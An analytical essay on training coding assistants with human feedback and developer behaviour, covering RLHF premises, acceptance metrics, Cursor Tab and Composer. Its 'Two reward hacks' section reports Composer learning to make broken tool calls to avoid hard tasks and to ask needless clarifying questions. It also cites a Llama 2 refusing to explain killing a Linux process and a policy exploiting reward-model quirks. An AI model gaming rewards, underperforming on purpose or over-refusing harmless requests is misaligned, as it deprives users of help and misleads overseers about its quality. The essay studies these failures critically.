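A harder problem for the premise is that a program checks all 30 instructions. Zhong and colleagues propose using their checks as a training reward. If much of what tests miss is line length, documentation format and error handling, a laboratory can add more checks without using human feedback. An older and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), has a similar implication. METR's staff reviewed 15 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. Three of those four had formatting or typing errors, which standard tools can detect. But all four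 also lacked adequate tests of their own, and two were hard to read or maintain, or had other quality problems. These faults are much harder to check automatically.

There is also evidence that tests already track taste quite well. *Beyond Pass@k* combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review into one score, using annotations by 120 developers. Across six model families, the paper reports a correlation of 0.92 between this score and the share of problems solved at the first attempt. This correlation matters less if it mostly reflects stronger models doing better at everything, because RLHF compares several answers by the same model to the same request, and two correct answers can still differ a lot in readability.

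Premise 1 is therefore true, but only some of what tests miss requires human judgment. People are needed to judge, for example, whether a name is apt, whether an abstraction is worth its complexity and whether a change suits the project.

### Premise 2: examples are a poor way to teach taste

Pappu and colleagues argue that to align a model by fine-tuning alone, a laboratory would have to curate a high-quality dataset that matches its intended users' goals. The median example shows that imitation is also a poor way to convey what to avoid. Besides the correct function A and the faulty function B, suppose there is a function C that calls Python's own median function. Fine-tuning on A makes A more likely, and because probabilities add up to one, everything else becomes less likely in total. But A alone does not distinguish C, which is also a good answer, from B. If a developer prefers A to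 B and C to B, those two comparisons identify B as the one to avoid.

Leike and colleagues give another reason to prefer judgments to demonstrations. A demonstrator has to know how to do the task nearly optimally, and a model that imitates her usually won't be much better at it than she is. A developer who only judges results can reward a solution she would not have thought of herself.

These points favour comparisons over examples, but they don't favour reinforcement learning in particular. DPO gets the same negative signal from the same comparisons, and a failing test is also a negative signal.

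Imitation can also go further than the premise suggests. Lambert reports that he and his colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder, an open code model, on examples of questions and answers in a few hours. On coding questions, GPT-4 then preferred the new model's answers to the original's more than 95% of the time. He admits that this test wasn't rigorous, and the original model was easy to beat because nobody had trained it to answer questions. Still, the improvement was large and required no human comparisons.

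A developer could also write down her preferences instead of relying on examples, but models may not follow them all. When Zhong and colleagues gave leading models five of their instructions for each task, even the best model followed all five on only about half of the tasks. Those models date from 2025, and the ability to follow several instructions at once tends to improve quickly. Written instructions also only help with preferences the developer can put into words. Premise 3 is about the preferences she can't.

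### Premise 3: judging is easier than specifying or writing

One of Leike and colleagues' two central assumptions is that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. "Easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If they are right, people can train a model to do things they couldn't do themselves.

The comparison with specifying is at least as important for code, where developers have preferences but no formula for them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage over other techniques where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but difficult to formalise. Readability fits that description well, but correctness fits it less well because running the code is often more reliable than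 judging it by impression.

There is little direct evidence that judging code is easier than writing it. In pilot studies, Dibia and colleagues found signs that deciding whether two functions were equivalent was easier than solving the exercise from scratch. But one of the two functions was always a correct solution, and a developer at work doesn't have a correct solution to compare against.

Leike and colleagues also note an exception for tasks with very few possible answers, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Suppose a developer asks whether two parts of a program can safely call a function at the same time. If the assistant says "yes", she has to do the whole analysis herself to check the answer. They propose asking for an explanation as well, since explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

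The larger difficulty is that their assumption concerns outcomes, and a developer who reviews code mostly sees only the text of a change, perhaps with some test results. The outcomes come later, when customers use the software or a colleague has to modify it. To judge a change by reading it, she has to predict these outcomes, which may be no easier than writing the change, particularly if it is hundreds of lines long. Leike and colleagues expected people to need help with complex tasks, and proposed that they use already trained assistants to evaluate the next one. That might work, but the reward would then depend partly on the earlier assistants.

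Easy judgments can also be wrong, and developers do approve incorrect code. Premise 3 doesn't specify how often, but an assistant trained on their approval will learn from the mistakes too. People also sometimes disagree. In Dibia and colleagues' study, raters gave the same function identical ratings on the five-point scale half of the time, and were within one point of each other three-quarters of the time. That is enough agreement to learn from, but it limits the precision of any reward based on these ratings.

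### Premise 4: the reward carries over, and skill survives

Developers can judge only a tiny fraction of what an assistant writes in training, so the reward has to be accurate for the rest. Leike and colleagues' other assumption is that it can be. They reason that most people learn what others intend, and that machine learning has been good at other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They acknowledge that learned models perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data.

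They also argue that a suitable reward must exist, because if at least one behaviour avoids the incentives people don't want, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. This is true but doesn't help much, because it would be equally true of a reward made of tests. The important question is whether a laboratory can find such a reward from the feedback it has.

#### The alignment tax

The second half of the premise concerns the alignment tax, a loss of performance on standard benchmarks after RLHF. Pappu and colleagues warn that RLHF may cause this loss in code completion models, citing Ouyang and colleagues, who observed it in InstructGPT.

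Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested this for code. They took language models of various sizes that they had already fine-tuned on Python from GitHub, trained them with RLHF based on ordinary conversations, and measured them on HumanEval. The small models generally got worse and the large ones got better. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, improved whether it had one attempt at each problem or as many as 100. The result with many attempts matters because RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied, which could have made it less likely to find a solution in repeated tries. To compare the model fairly before and after RLHF, they tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each version and kept the best.

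This result is often a reason for optimism, and it does suggest that the tax is avoidable, but the gains were modest. With a couple of code examples in its prompt, the original model did slightly better than the RLHF model. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, which tends to make models write worse code.

A more serious limitation is that the feedback contained hardly any code. Nobody asked the people who gave it to test the models' programming, and most of them probably couldn't program well. The experiment therefore shows that training a large model on conversational preferences needn't damage its coding, but not that a reward learned from developers' judgments of some code is accurate for other code, as premise 4 requires.

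This evidence is also dated. HumanEval consists of short exercises, and laboratories now train coding assistants on test results as well as preferences, which could offset or hide any loss of correctness from training on preferences. Zhong and colleagues found more recent evidence of tension between taste and correctness, although their study involves prompts and not training. On realistic tasks, they added five style instructions that weren't supposed to affect what the code does. In relative terms, the average share of problems solved fell by about 6% when the instructions were added together and by about 9% when they were added one at a time over several rounds of editing. The loss isn't inevitable, since Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more problems with the five instructions in its prompt than without them.

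#### Objective mismatch

*The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, disputes the assumption that a rising reward means an improving model. RLHF has three parts: the reward model, policy training and evaluation of the finished model. Each part has its own measure of success, and nothing guarantees that these measures move together, so a laboratory can do well on each part and still get a bad result. The paper calls this problem "objective mismatch".

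With a coding assistant, for example, labellers might slightly prefer functions with comments, and the reward model might learn to predict their choices fairly well. The policy could then learn during training to comment every line, because that raises the score further. The reward would rise throughout, while benchmark results would stay the same because comments don't affect tests. The problem would become visible only when developers started deleting the comments.

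Lambert and Calandra give the example of a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The model had apparently learned to avoid talk of killing, even in a request that any developer would recognise as harmless.

They wrote a position paper and don't measure how much harm mismatch does. Some of the best evidence for mismatch comes from Bai and colleagues' experiments on general conversation. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score well on the first reward model, and scored it with the second as well. The two scores broadly agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher than the second's, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the reward model it was training against.

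Their reward model was also less accurate at comparing better answers. Its accuracy was 74% on comparisons of early models' answers, 70% on comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had helped select, and 67% on comparisons that included answers from RLHF models. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing as the answers improved. Bai and colleagues responded by collecting new comparisons roughly every week, and in a controlled test people preferred the model trained on the fresher mixture. New comparisons therefore help, but people have to keep correcting the reward model as the answers improve.

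Premise 4 is the weakest of the first four. Large models can probably go through RLHF without losing much skill, but a learned reward is reliable only near the outputs people have judged, and training is meant to move the model away from those outputs.

### Premise 5: no other method does better

None of the three sources really defends this premise. Pappu and colleagues call RLHF the dominant way to align large models with users' preferences, but a method can be dominant without being the best. They compare RLHF with only one alternative, a close relative of DPO, and they compare the two on memorisation rather than code quality.

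Lambert's essay calls code a good field for RLHF, partly because coding assistants are already valuable products and 88% of developers in a GitHub survey felt more productive with one. But Lambert describes GitHub's assistant, Copilot, as using a base code model, which simply predicts what comes next, so its popularity at the time is not evidence for RLHF.

His other main reason points away from human feedback altogether. Code is attractive, he says, partly because laboratories may need fewer human preference labels for it. He expected them to calculate the reward by running the code, and sketched a scale:

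| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The code has a syntax error | −2 |
| The code runs only in part | Between −1 and 0, depending on how much runs |
| The code runs | Between 0 and 1, depending on how many tests pass |

If two of a suite's ten tests use lists of even length, function B would earn 0.8 on this scale and function A would earn 1. Interconnects said this approach could become a younger sibling of RLHF with ten times the market penetration. Laboratories have since adopted verifiable rewards widely, so the prediction of growth was right, even if the tenfold figure was not exact.

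RLHF has alternatives besides tests, including Zhong and colleagues' automatic style checks. METR also raised the possibility in 2025 that AI judges could reward the qualities that tests can't measure. Premise 5 depends on how RLHF compares with all of these methods and with combinations of them, and it is an assumption until someone makes that comparison.

### Which conclusion follows

The weak conclusion needs premise 1 and a modest version of premise 3, in which developers' judgments contain some accurate information about what tests miss. Both are well supported. In the shipping example, most developers who read the special case for $60 orders would object to it, and their objection is information that the test doesn't provide. That information would be useful even if examples could teach the same lesson or another method taught it better, so the weak conclusion doesn't depend on premises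 2, 4 or 5.

The claim that RLHF is the *most promising* method depends on all five premises. Because it compares RLHF with other methods, it fails if training on good examples would work as well (premise 2), if the reward breaks down in training (premise 4) or if a rival method is better (premise 5).

The strong conclusion doesn't depend on premises 1, 2 and 5, because RLHF could be enough to align an assistant even if tests or examples were also enough. It needs much stronger versions of the other two premises. Developers' judgments would have to be right as well as easy to make, because a developer who accepts the special case without reading it teaches the assistant to write more special cases. The learned reward would also have to stay accurate while the policy searches for ways to raise it.

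The argument also depends on two assumptions that none of the five premises mentions. One is that a developer's approval amounts to alignment, even when she approves of something that harms her or somebody else. The other is that one assistant can serve a whole population of users with conflicting tastes. Leike and colleagues considered only one agent and one user. They explicitly set aside whose preferences the agent should follow, how to combine different users' preferences and when the agent should disobey. They warned that success was not guaranteed even for a single user.

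## Training on what developers accept, keep and correct

Behavioural feedback is far more plentiful than paid comparisons. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, handles over 400 million requests a day. Not every request leads to a suggestion, but each suggestion gets a reaction from someone working on her own code. This could help with the weakness in premise 4, because the vendor can keep collecting reactions to whatever the model currently writes. But the vendor first has to decide how much reward to give each reaction.

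### Acceptance as a measure of value

GitHub first used acceptance to measure how useful Copilot was. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, emailed 17,420 users of the free preview and matched 2,047 survey responses to logs from the respondents' editors. The survey asked how far they agreed with twelve statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Developers in the study accepted 27% of the suggestions Copilot showed them. A developer's acceptance rate predicted how productive they felt better than any other measure in the logs, with a correlation of 0.24.

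Ziegler and colleagues reasoned that accepting a suggestion and then deleting it wastes a developer's time twice, so they also checked whether accepted suggestions were still unchanged after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. All of these measures predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance did, and the longer intervals generally did worse than the shorter ones.

This doesn't show that acceptance is the better reward. The survey measured how productive developers felt, and accepting many suggestions may feel productive whether or not the code is good. Ten minutes is also too short to expose an error like the one in function B, the faulty one-line median. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the responses. Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance for coarse monitoring of a system, which is a much less demanding use than training.

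### When to show a suggestion

A suggestion costs the developer time even if she rejects it, because she has to read it first. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used this to work out when Copilot should show one at all. Let $V$ be the time she needs to read the suggestion, $L$ the time she waits for it, $E$ the time she spends editing it if she accepts, and $W$ the time she needs to write the code herself. If she accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion takes $V + L + pE + (1-p)W$ on average, and showing nothing takes $W$. (This assumes that rejecting a suggestion leaves her no faster or slower at writing the code.) The expected saving is

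$$\delta = p\,(W - E) - (V + L),$$

which is positive only if

$$p > P^* = \frac{V + L}{W - E}.$$

For example, suppose a developer would take 40 seconds to write the median function herself, while a suggestion would take 1 second to arrive, 5 seconds to read and 10 seconds to tidy up. The assistant should then show the suggestion only if she is more than 20% likely to accept it. If the suggestion took 20 seconds to read, the threshold would be 70%.

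This rule is meant to save the developer's time, which is closer to her interests than acceptance is. But the times are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variation, so they predicted $p$ instead and hid suggestions when it was low. They used two weeks of data from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 suggestions.

On past data, one version of Mozannar and colleagues' filter would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which developers had rejected. They calculate that the filter would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%. They expect this is an overestimate, and it is, partly because of an arithmetic error. Of every 100 suggestions, developers accepted 22.5. The filter would have hidden 52.9, including 4.6 that developers accepted, leaving 17.9 accepted suggestions out of 47.1, or 38%. The published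 formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6 accepted suggestions per 100 shown.

The corrected sum also shows that the filter would have hidden a fifth of the suggestions that developers accepted. The acceptance rate can't measure this loss because it counts only suggestions shown on screen.

Acceptance also depends on what the developer is doing when the suggestion appears. Mozannar and colleagues used data from an earlier study of 21 programmers to predict whether suggestions would be accepted. Their predictions were 62% accurate using the editor's logs alone, and 84% accurate when they also knew the programmer's state, such as whether she was thinking or reading documentation. A rejection may therefore mean only that the suggestion came at a bad moment.

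### Cursor Tab

A filter like this leaves the language model unchanged. Copilot had one by 2022, according to Jain, who cites an outside programmer's analysis of its code. The filter computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab on developers' reactions so that the model itself would learn when to suggest nothing.

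Jain explains the method with a simple reward: 0.75 if the developer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If she accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 25% and negative when it is below. For example, a suggestion with a 60% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.35, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Showing nothing always earns zero, so the best policy makes a suggestion only when the developer is more than 25% likely to accept it.

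The same method works for any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. With a reward of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection, the expected reward is $p(1-t) - t(1-p) = p - t$. If acceptance has a reward of $a$ and rejection a penalty of $b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. Only the ratio of the two matters, so doubling both would leave the 25% threshold unchanged.

In Mozannar and colleagues' terms, a 25% threshold suits a developer who saves three times as much time on an accepted suggestion as she loses on a rejected one. That ratio can't be right for every suggestion, because some take much longer to read than others. Jain says the reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size.

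#### Why the training needs fresh data

Cursor can't calculate how a small change to Tab's weights would affect a developer's decision to press a key. The policy gradient avoids the need to:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is the state of the developer's code, and $a$ is what Tab does, which is either to make a particular suggestion or to show nothing. $R(s,a)$ is the reward, $J(\theta)$ is its average, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the average fastest. The formula follows from writing the average reward in one state as $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) R(s,a)$. Only the probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient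 of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore also an average over Tab's own actions, so Cursor can estimate it from a sample of them.

Each logged suggestion changes the model slightly. If Tab offers a suggestion 50 times and developers accept it 30 times, the acceptances add 22.5 and the 20 rejections subtract 5, for a total reward of 17.5, and the model will offer it more often. If they accept it only 5 times, the total is −7.5, and the model will offer it less.

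The average has to be over the current model's actions, and every update changes the model. If an update made Tab start suggesting a call to Python's own median function, the existing logs might contain no developer reactions to that suggestion. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and collect data on it before it can update the model again. At the time of the post, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

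#### What the higher acceptance rate means

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This benefits anyone who finds suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show that the suggestions themselves got better.

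GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next-edit suggestions, which predict changes to existing code. It compared each release with its predecessor in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Treating the published figures as relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions changed as follows:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
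|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release clearly gave developers more of the suggestions they wanted. The later two mostly removed unwanted ones, which was GitHub's aim in May, after developers had complained about getting too many suggestions. Other developers had asked for more, so showing fewer could disappoint them.

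JetBrains, which makes code editors, tested a filter that hides suggestions developers are unlikely to accept (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*). The acceptance rate rose by 33% for Python, 47% for Java and 48% for Kotlin, but the share of new code that came from completion fell by 10–14%. Those falls were not statistically significant, with only 60 to 150 users in each group. A larger test, with about 3,500 Kotlin users, added a second model that decides whether to generate a suggestion at all. Acceptance rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completion fell by 2.4%, and both changes were significant.

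JetBrains was also testing its own product, and it filtered suggestions, whereas Cursor retrained the model. Still, these results make it harder to treat a higher acceptance rate as evidence that an assistant is more helpful. De Moor and colleagues doubt that their measures capture productivity, and cite a trial in which experienced developers felt about 20% faster with AI but were about 20% slower.

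### What acceptance alone would reward

Training on acceptance can also push the model toward shorter suggestions. Tab might have a three-line function to offer, where each line has an 80% chance of being what the developer wants if the previous lines were. She would then accept the first line 80% of the time and the whole function 51% of the time. Under Jain's simplified reward, the expected reward is 0.55 for the first line and 0.26 for the function, so training favors offering only the first line, even if the developer would rather have the function.

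Mozannar and colleagues found some evidence of this bias. They trained a model on Copilot's data to predict acceptance, then took correct solutions to the 164 HumanEval exercises and cut each one off at every possible point. The model then picked the piece that a developer was most likely to accept. When it was given only the description of the exercise, its picks varied widely in length. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, it picked a piece that ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 exercises, and only the first token in at least 40. A single token of a correct solution is almost useless. But the model may have learned the bias from the data because Copilot showed developers many short suggestions in the first place.

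According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's suggestions, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple ones. It now also tracks "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that developers accept and then keep. For example, a developer who accepts a function and deletes it a minute later would raise the acceptance rate but add no retained characters.

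GitHub reports that a new completion model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Together, these figures are more informative than a higher acceptance rate alone, which a model could achieve just by making fewer or shorter suggestions. However, counting characters favours verbose code, because the longer of two correct functions scores higher even when developers are equally likely to keep either one.

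Similarly, an early version of the model learned during training to write longer completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary ones. That model was rewarded for what GitHub describes as quality, relevance and helpfulness, rather than for retained characters. The next-edit model learns from another AI model's scores. Neither is a clear example of training directly on what developers accept, although GitHub does select for acceptance when it tests dozens of candidate models a month and releases the ones that do best with users.

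#### Augment's reward model

Augment Code, another maker of coding assistants, claims to have trained a reward model on developers' behaviour. Its *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) gives a good reason for not using paid labellers: someone could take a day to understand a million-line codebase well enough to judge a single suggestion. Asking developers to choose between two suggestions would interrupt their work. Augment instead recorded the state of the code and the sequence of changes developers made to it. It says this gave its reward model 100 times as much data as comparisons would have. The data came from its own staff and from open-source developers who opted in.

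Augment's announcement doesn't explain which behaviour counts as good, so it is hard to tell what the model learned to optimise. In the text, Augment equates the benefit with doubling the model's size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data, but in the chart's caption it equates the benefit with doubling the training data. Both comparisons use accuracy on a benchmark that Augment built. The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence for the method.

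### Composer and real-time RL

A completion model gets a quick answer to a single suggestion. Composer, Cursor's model for coding agents, returns a whole set of changes, and a developer may object to one part and keep the rest. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that such a simulation can reproduce the computer well but not the person directing the agent, so in March 2026 they described a second stage that learns from real users. They call it "real-time RL", and it works in a cycle:

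1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from developers' sessions with the current version and turns the developers' responses into rewards.
2. It adjusts all of the model's weights to raise the reward.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, to look for serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to developers.

A cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters, as with Tab, because the data should come from the version that Cursor is about to update. Even data from that version gives a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also make them more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

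But the fast cycle limits what Composer can learn from. Most developers respond within an hour of an edit. If function B fails three days after it is added, Cursor may have replaced the model a dozen times. Cursor could still link the failure to the edit, but the data would come from an old version of the model. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because developers will judge a finished result. That would help with errors visible when the agent stops, but not with those that appear days later.

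In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and developers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Latency, the time developers wait, fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and 80% of edits persisted before, 81.8% would persist afterwards, a plausible and useful improvement for a product with many users. However, Cursor doesn't give the original rates, the number of developers, the margins of error or how long an edit had to last. Faster responses, rather than better code, might also explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

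### Two reward hacks

Real-time RL also taught Composer two behaviours that Cursor didn't want. Both are reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

#### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, presumably because it seemed uninformative. In policy gradient training, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero.

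Suppose success has a reward of 1, failure has a reward of −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task. A real attempt then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken tool call gets zero, so training favors the broken call. Over many updates, Composer became less likely to attempt difficult tasks and more likely to make broken calls. It behaved as if it were failing on purpose on the tasks where developers needed the most help. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

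Tab stays silent for the same reason. It earns zero reward by showing nothing, and Cursor wants it to do so when a suggestion would probably fail. Composer had learned to use an equivalent option that Cursor had not intended to provide.

#### Clarifying questions

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, and asking a question instead avoided that penalty. This hack was harder to recognise because clarifying questions are often desirable.

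Developers want an assistant to ask questions up to a point, for example about an unexplained shipping threshold. But a developer who has already said exactly what she wants gains nothing from another question. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply without a correction. They don't say what the quirk was. One possibility is that the reward penalized bad edits heavily and rewarded good edits only slightly, which would make asking the better option for nearly every request.

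Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through its monitoring and changed the reward. It doesn't describe the new version, but one option would be to penalize questions. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question −0.2, Composer should edit whenever the chance of a good edit is above 40%. The threshold would be 50% with no penalty for questions and 10% with a penalty of 0.8. Raising the penalty would reduce unnecessary questions but make the agent guess more often. The right penalty depends on how ambiguous the request is, how much damage a wrong edit could do and how much the developer minds being interrupted.

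### Does a higher reward mean a better model?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time RL gives a model more ways to cheat, since every step from collecting the data to computing the reward can have a flaw. They think cheating is also easier to catch, because real users complain when the agent doesn't help them. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model", so any cheating reveals a flaw in the reward.

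This conditional statement is true if "captures" means that the reward ranks every possible behaviour as users would, and "better" means better by users' own standards. But the vendor still has to find such a reward, as it does under Leike and colleagues' argument that a suitable one must exist. At least twice, Cursor's reward ranked behaviours differently from how users would.

A reward can also stop reflecting what users want as the model changes. Suppose half of an agent's edits are good, and developers keep 90% of the good edits and 40% of the bad ones. They keep 65% overall, and whether they keep an edit is a fair guide to its quality. Now suppose training leads the agent to write longer changes that are harder to check, and developers keep 80% of the bad edits and still 90% of the good ones. Even if the share of good edits falls to 40%, developers will keep 84% of all edits, so the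 reward will rise although the model has become worse. Baumann and colleagues' findings on code survival and vulnerabilities suggest that this could happen.

The argument about complaints holds to some extent for failures that developers notice. An agent that keeps breaking its tool calls will quickly annoy people, whereas in a simulation it would just get a higher score. But Cursor says it caught the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the share of edits, which is a measure outside the reward. Its tests before each release are another such check. These checks seem to do more than the definition to keep the model useful, but they work only for problems that somebody has thought to measure.

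### Newer systems and independent checks

Cursor's more recent reports put less emphasis on live feedback. In the main text of its Composer 2 report, published in the same month as the post on real-time RL, Cursor describes no reward from live users. It trained Composer 2 in simulated sessions, rewarding correct, concise code as well as style and communication. It penalized habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When new bad habits appeared during training, such as writing long reasoning in code comments, Cursor sometimes added another reward to correct them.

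It even replaced the developer's impatience with a formula. The penalty for effort is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the text the model generates, the tool calls it makes and the number of turns it takes, and $k$ and $q$ control the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, and going from 8 units to 15 also costs 2. The idea is that a developer minds a delay more on a quick task than on one that takes hundreds of steps anyway. That sounds right, but it is the company's assumption about developers and not something the model learned from their reactions.

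Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* doesn't mention real-time RL either, but it describes a solution to a problem that live feedback shares. When a long session gets a single reward, it is hard to tell which step went wrong. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final score. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to behave that way without the hint. A developer's complaint at the end of a session may likewise not identify the step that caused the trouble.

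Cursor may still be using live feedback, but nobody can credit its models' progress to that feedback. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5, but it also had extra pretraining on code and a great deal of simulated practice.

All the results for Tab, Composer, Copilot and Augment's model come from the companies that sell them, and there appears to be no independent test of what training on live reactions adds. Outside benchmarks exist for the finished models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports, for example, that Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 8.8 minutes for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort. But this compares whole products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of live feedback. That would require giving similar groups of developers the same model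 with and without that stage of training, then having people outside the company check the code as well as count how much of it survived.

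## When developers approve of wrong code

Outside checks matter because a developer can reject code that works or approve code that doesn't. Suppose an assistant writes 100 functions, 60 of them correct, and developers approve 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. That 30% is the false positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that judges approve.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
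| Approved | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Rejected | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Developers approve 66 functions, and 18% of those are wrong. Now suppose training raises the false positive rate to 48% and changes nothing else, so the assistant is no better at programming than before. Developers then approve 19 of the 40 wrong functions, total approval rises to 73%, and 26% of the approved functions are wrong.

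A laboratory that collects only approvals sees only the right-hand column, where a real improvement could produce the same number. If the assistant wrote 72 correct functions instead of 60 and the judges did not change, they would also approve 73 functions, but only 11% of those would be wrong. Somebody has to check the code to tell the two cases apart.

Even with mistaken approvals, training should favour correct code when the model can write it, because developers in the example approve correct functions three times as often as wrong ones. The trouble comes from problems the model can't solve. Suppose developers approve 10% of functions with obvious errors and 70% of functions with subtle ones. If a third of the wrong functions have subtle errors, the false positive rate is 30%. If training raises the share with subtle errors to 63%, the rate becomes 48%, even though the developers are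 no less careful. Function B, the faulty one-line median, has a subtle error, and a developer who tries it only on 1, 2, 3 will probably approve it.

### How well people judge code

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people compare code by asking 18 developers which of two programs was more correct, faster or more secure. In the correctness pairs, one program was a human-written solution and the other was a model's attempt that had failed a test. Three developers judged each pair. Their majority view counted as the answer, and an undecided pair scored half a point. The last three columns below are calculated from the published scores.

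| Question | Accuracy | Chose the better program | Undecided | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% |

Developers usually saw no difference between the two programs, so the low security score doesn't mean that they preferred vulnerable code. That is still bad for training, because a reward from people who can't see a vulnerability won't discourage it. On efficiency, by contrast, developers picked the slower program in about a fifth of the pairs. They never reported low confidence on any of the three questions.

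In everyday work, developers are probably right less than 84.9% of the time when they judge whether code is correct. The people in the study chose between a right and a wrong program, which is easier than deciding whether a single program is right, and three people spent an average of 7.8 minutes each on every pair. A developer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion takes a few seconds and has no one to outvote her if she is wrong. But she knows her own project, an advantage the people in the study couldn't have had.

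Developers can also be wrongly confident in code they helped to write. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related tasks, such as encrypting a string or opening files only from a permitted folder. They gave 33 of them, chosen at random, access to an assistant that used Codex, an early OpenAI code model. Those 33 wrote insecure solutions more often than the others on four of the five tasks, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure.

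The study was small, and the size of the effect on security is uncertain. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people who wrote without one. Perry and colleagues' results on their C task were also mixed. The false confidence is the more troubling finding for RLHF, because a developer who believes her code is secure has no reason to reject the assistant's suggestions.

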